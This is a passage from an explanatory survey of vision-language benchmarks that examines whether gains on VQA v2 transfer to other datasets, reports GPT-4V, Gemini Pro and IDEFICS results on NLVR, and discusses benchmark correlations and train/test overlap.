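Models in these comparisons differ by several points, and smaller differences transfer less reliably. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) found this in *FRAMES-VQA* when they fine-tuned PaliGemma, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, on VQA v2 in several ways. They tested the fine-tuned versions without further training on VizWiz, on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photos, and on OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge.

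| Fine-tuning on VQA v2 | VQA v2 validation | VizWiz | TextVQA | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.42 | 16.84 | 14.86 | 28.60 |
| Ordinary | 86.29 | 22.92 | 42.08 | 48.30 |
| LP-FT: output layer first, then the rest | 85.97 | 19.01 | 31.41 | 43.27 |
| FTP: limits how far the weights can move | 81.77 | 25.67 | 49.12 | 51.07 |
| SPD: restrains only some layers | 87.39 | 23.05 | 43.56 | 50.11 |

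Ordinary fine-tuning and LP-FT differ by 0.3 points on VQA v2 but by almost 11 points on TextVQA. FTP loses 4.5 points on VQA v2, where it ranks second to last among these methods, but has the best score on the other three datasets.

The larger gains between model generations do carry over. PaliGemma with ordinary fine-tuning beats the 2017 model Up-Down by about 23 points on VQA v2's validation questions, and by about 38 points on the counterexamples that Dancette and colleagues collected from them. Progress since 2017 therefore can't have come mainly from shortcuts that fail on the counterexamples.

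### The original NLVR

NLVR, an earlier dataset by Suhr and colleagues, removes most of the difficulty of recognising things because its images contain only coloured shapes, either scattered in boxes or stacked in towers. A model must decide whether a sentence about the image is true. One detail can decide the answer, such as whether a small black triangle touches the wall of a box. The dataset's construction also controls for language priors.

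In *A Surprising Failure?*, Wu, Brantley and Artzi (2024) tested three general models on NLVR's 5,940 public test items. They queried OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro between late December 2023 and mid-January 2024. The third was IDEFICS, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy, no examples in the prompt (%) | Accuracy, five examples (%) | Share of "true" answers, no examples (%) |
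|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 59.9 | 58.0 | 58 |
| Gemini Pro | 49.9 | 51.5 | 16 |
| IDEFICS | 55.9 | 45.1 | 98 |

Always answering "true" would score 56.2%, people score 95.4%, and a specialised network from 2021 reached 78.3%. IDEFICS answered "true" to almost everything, so its 55.9% does not show any ability at the task. Gemini Pro tended to answer "false" and got only 20% of the true items right.

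Even GPT-4V's lead of 3.7 points over a constant answer is uncertain. The test items are 990 combinations of sentence and image, each with its boxes in six different orders. If only those 990 combinations are independent, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-4V's 59.9% is about three points either way. The interval is probably wider, because the combinations use only 266 different sentences.

Fine-tuning IDEFICS on NLVR's training data raised its accuracy to 59.7%, so an unfamiliar format was probably not the only problem. Wu and colleagues did not test BEiT-3 or the other leading NLVR2 models on NLVR, so their results don't show whether gains on NLVR2 carry over to it. They do show that general models which handled photos well in early 2024 could fail at precise spatial judgements about simple shapes. General models have improved a great deal since, so these scores should not be taken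 as estimates for current systems.

### How well one benchmark predicts another

In *What Are We Measuring When We Evaluate Large Vision-Language Models?*, Tiong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested transfer across many tasks rather than between a single pair of datasets. They fine-tuned four models on each of 23 tasks and tested them on 29, which gave 2,784 scores, including those from before fine-tuning. VQA v2 was the second most useful task to train on. Scores on captioning and question answering were closely correlated, and a single factor, probably general ability, accounted for most of the pattern.

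After removing that factor, Tiong and colleagues found six narrower ones, including separate factors for reading text and for multi-step reasoning. VQA v2 is therefore likely to predict performance on other general question-answering tests better than on specialised ones. They also found that a task's typical answer length strongly affected transfer, so some of the similarity between benchmarks may come from their format.

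A correlation between two benchmarks may mean only that some models are better at everything. For example, in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 45 models' scores on different document tasks had an average correlation of 0.66, which dropped to 0.09 after controlling for each model's general ability. If VQA v2 behaves similarly, a gain on it should carry over to many other tests when it comes from a generally stronger model, but may not carry over to any when it comes from a change aimed at VQA v2.

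*Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares how recent general models rank on each benchmark with their average ranking over many benchmarks. Rankings on AI2D, which consists of questions about diagrams, agreed best with the average. Rankings on GQA, whose short questions about everyday photos resemble those of VQA v2, agreed particularly poorly.

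Image-recognition accuracy is also a doubtful guide to VQA v2 scores. *An Empirical Study of Training End-to-End Vision-and-Language Transformers* (2021), the paper that introduced METER, compares VQA v2 scores with the ImageNet scores of the models' image encoders and finds a correlation of −0.09, with a p-value of 0.88. Judging by these two figures, the comparison covered only about five encoders. With so few, a correlation would have to be stronger than ±0.88 to be significant at the 5% level.

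### Photos and questions that models have already seen

A model can gain points without a better method if its training data overlaps with the test. *12-in-1* (Lu, Goswami and colleagues, 2019) counted the photos shared among 12 vision-language datasets. None of the VQA v2 or NLVR2 test photos appeared in the other datasets' training or validation sets, but 94% of SNLI-VE's test photos were in Flickr30k's training or validation data. A model trained on Flickr30k's captions may therefore have been trained on the text that SNLI's writers worked from.

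Zhou and colleagues object that most models pretrain on captioned photos from COCO and Visual Genome, so they have already seen the photos in these benchmarks. For VQA v2's official test sets, Lu and colleagues' count suggests that the models have pretrained on similar photos but not on the test photos themselves. VQA v2's public photos are much more likely to appear in the pretraining data. They include every test photo of COCO's caption-retrieval task, and 43% of those test photos are also in Visual Genome. Validation scores, which Agrawal and colleagues used, therefore need more caution than test-standard scores.

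Lu and colleagues also removed every test photo from all the training sets, which cut the training data by about 11% on average. Separate models for each benchmark then scored 71.24 instead of 71.82 on VQA v2 and 76.53% instead of 76.72% on SNLI-VE, with no change on NLVR2. These small losses show the effect of having fewer examples. They do not measure the benefit of overlap, because each model was fine-tuned on one benchmark, without annotations from the others.

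Teams that also train on VQA v2's validation questions before a test submission gain a smaller advantage of the same kind. Doubling the balanced training data raised MCB's score by 3.1 points, so the extra questions might add one or two points to the score of a similar model, and probably less to that of a pretrained one. A one-point lead over a model trained without them is therefore weak evidence of a better method. Comparing the same model's test-standard scores with and without the validation questions would measure their effect directly.

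General models can gain from VQA v2 questions in their instruction data, the examples that teach them to follow requests. Tiong and colleagues excluded InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL from their study because these models had already been fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets. PaliGemma's results suggest how large the effect could be. Ordinary fine-tuning on VQA v2 raised its score there by 32 points and its average on VizWiz, TextVQA and OK-VQA by 18. Some of the gain carried over to those datasets, but a large part was specific to VQA v2. A general model that saw the same questions among many others would presumably gain less.

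In the same experiment, PaliGemma had already trained on many of the VQA-CP test questions. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the ordinary VQA v2 training set, where answer frequencies had not been reversed, and VQA-CP takes its test questions from VQA v2's training and validation sets combined. PaliGemma scored 86.21 on the VQA-CP test, almost exactly its score on ordinary VQA v2 validation questions, but because of this overlap the result doesn't show that it can handle changed answer frequencies.
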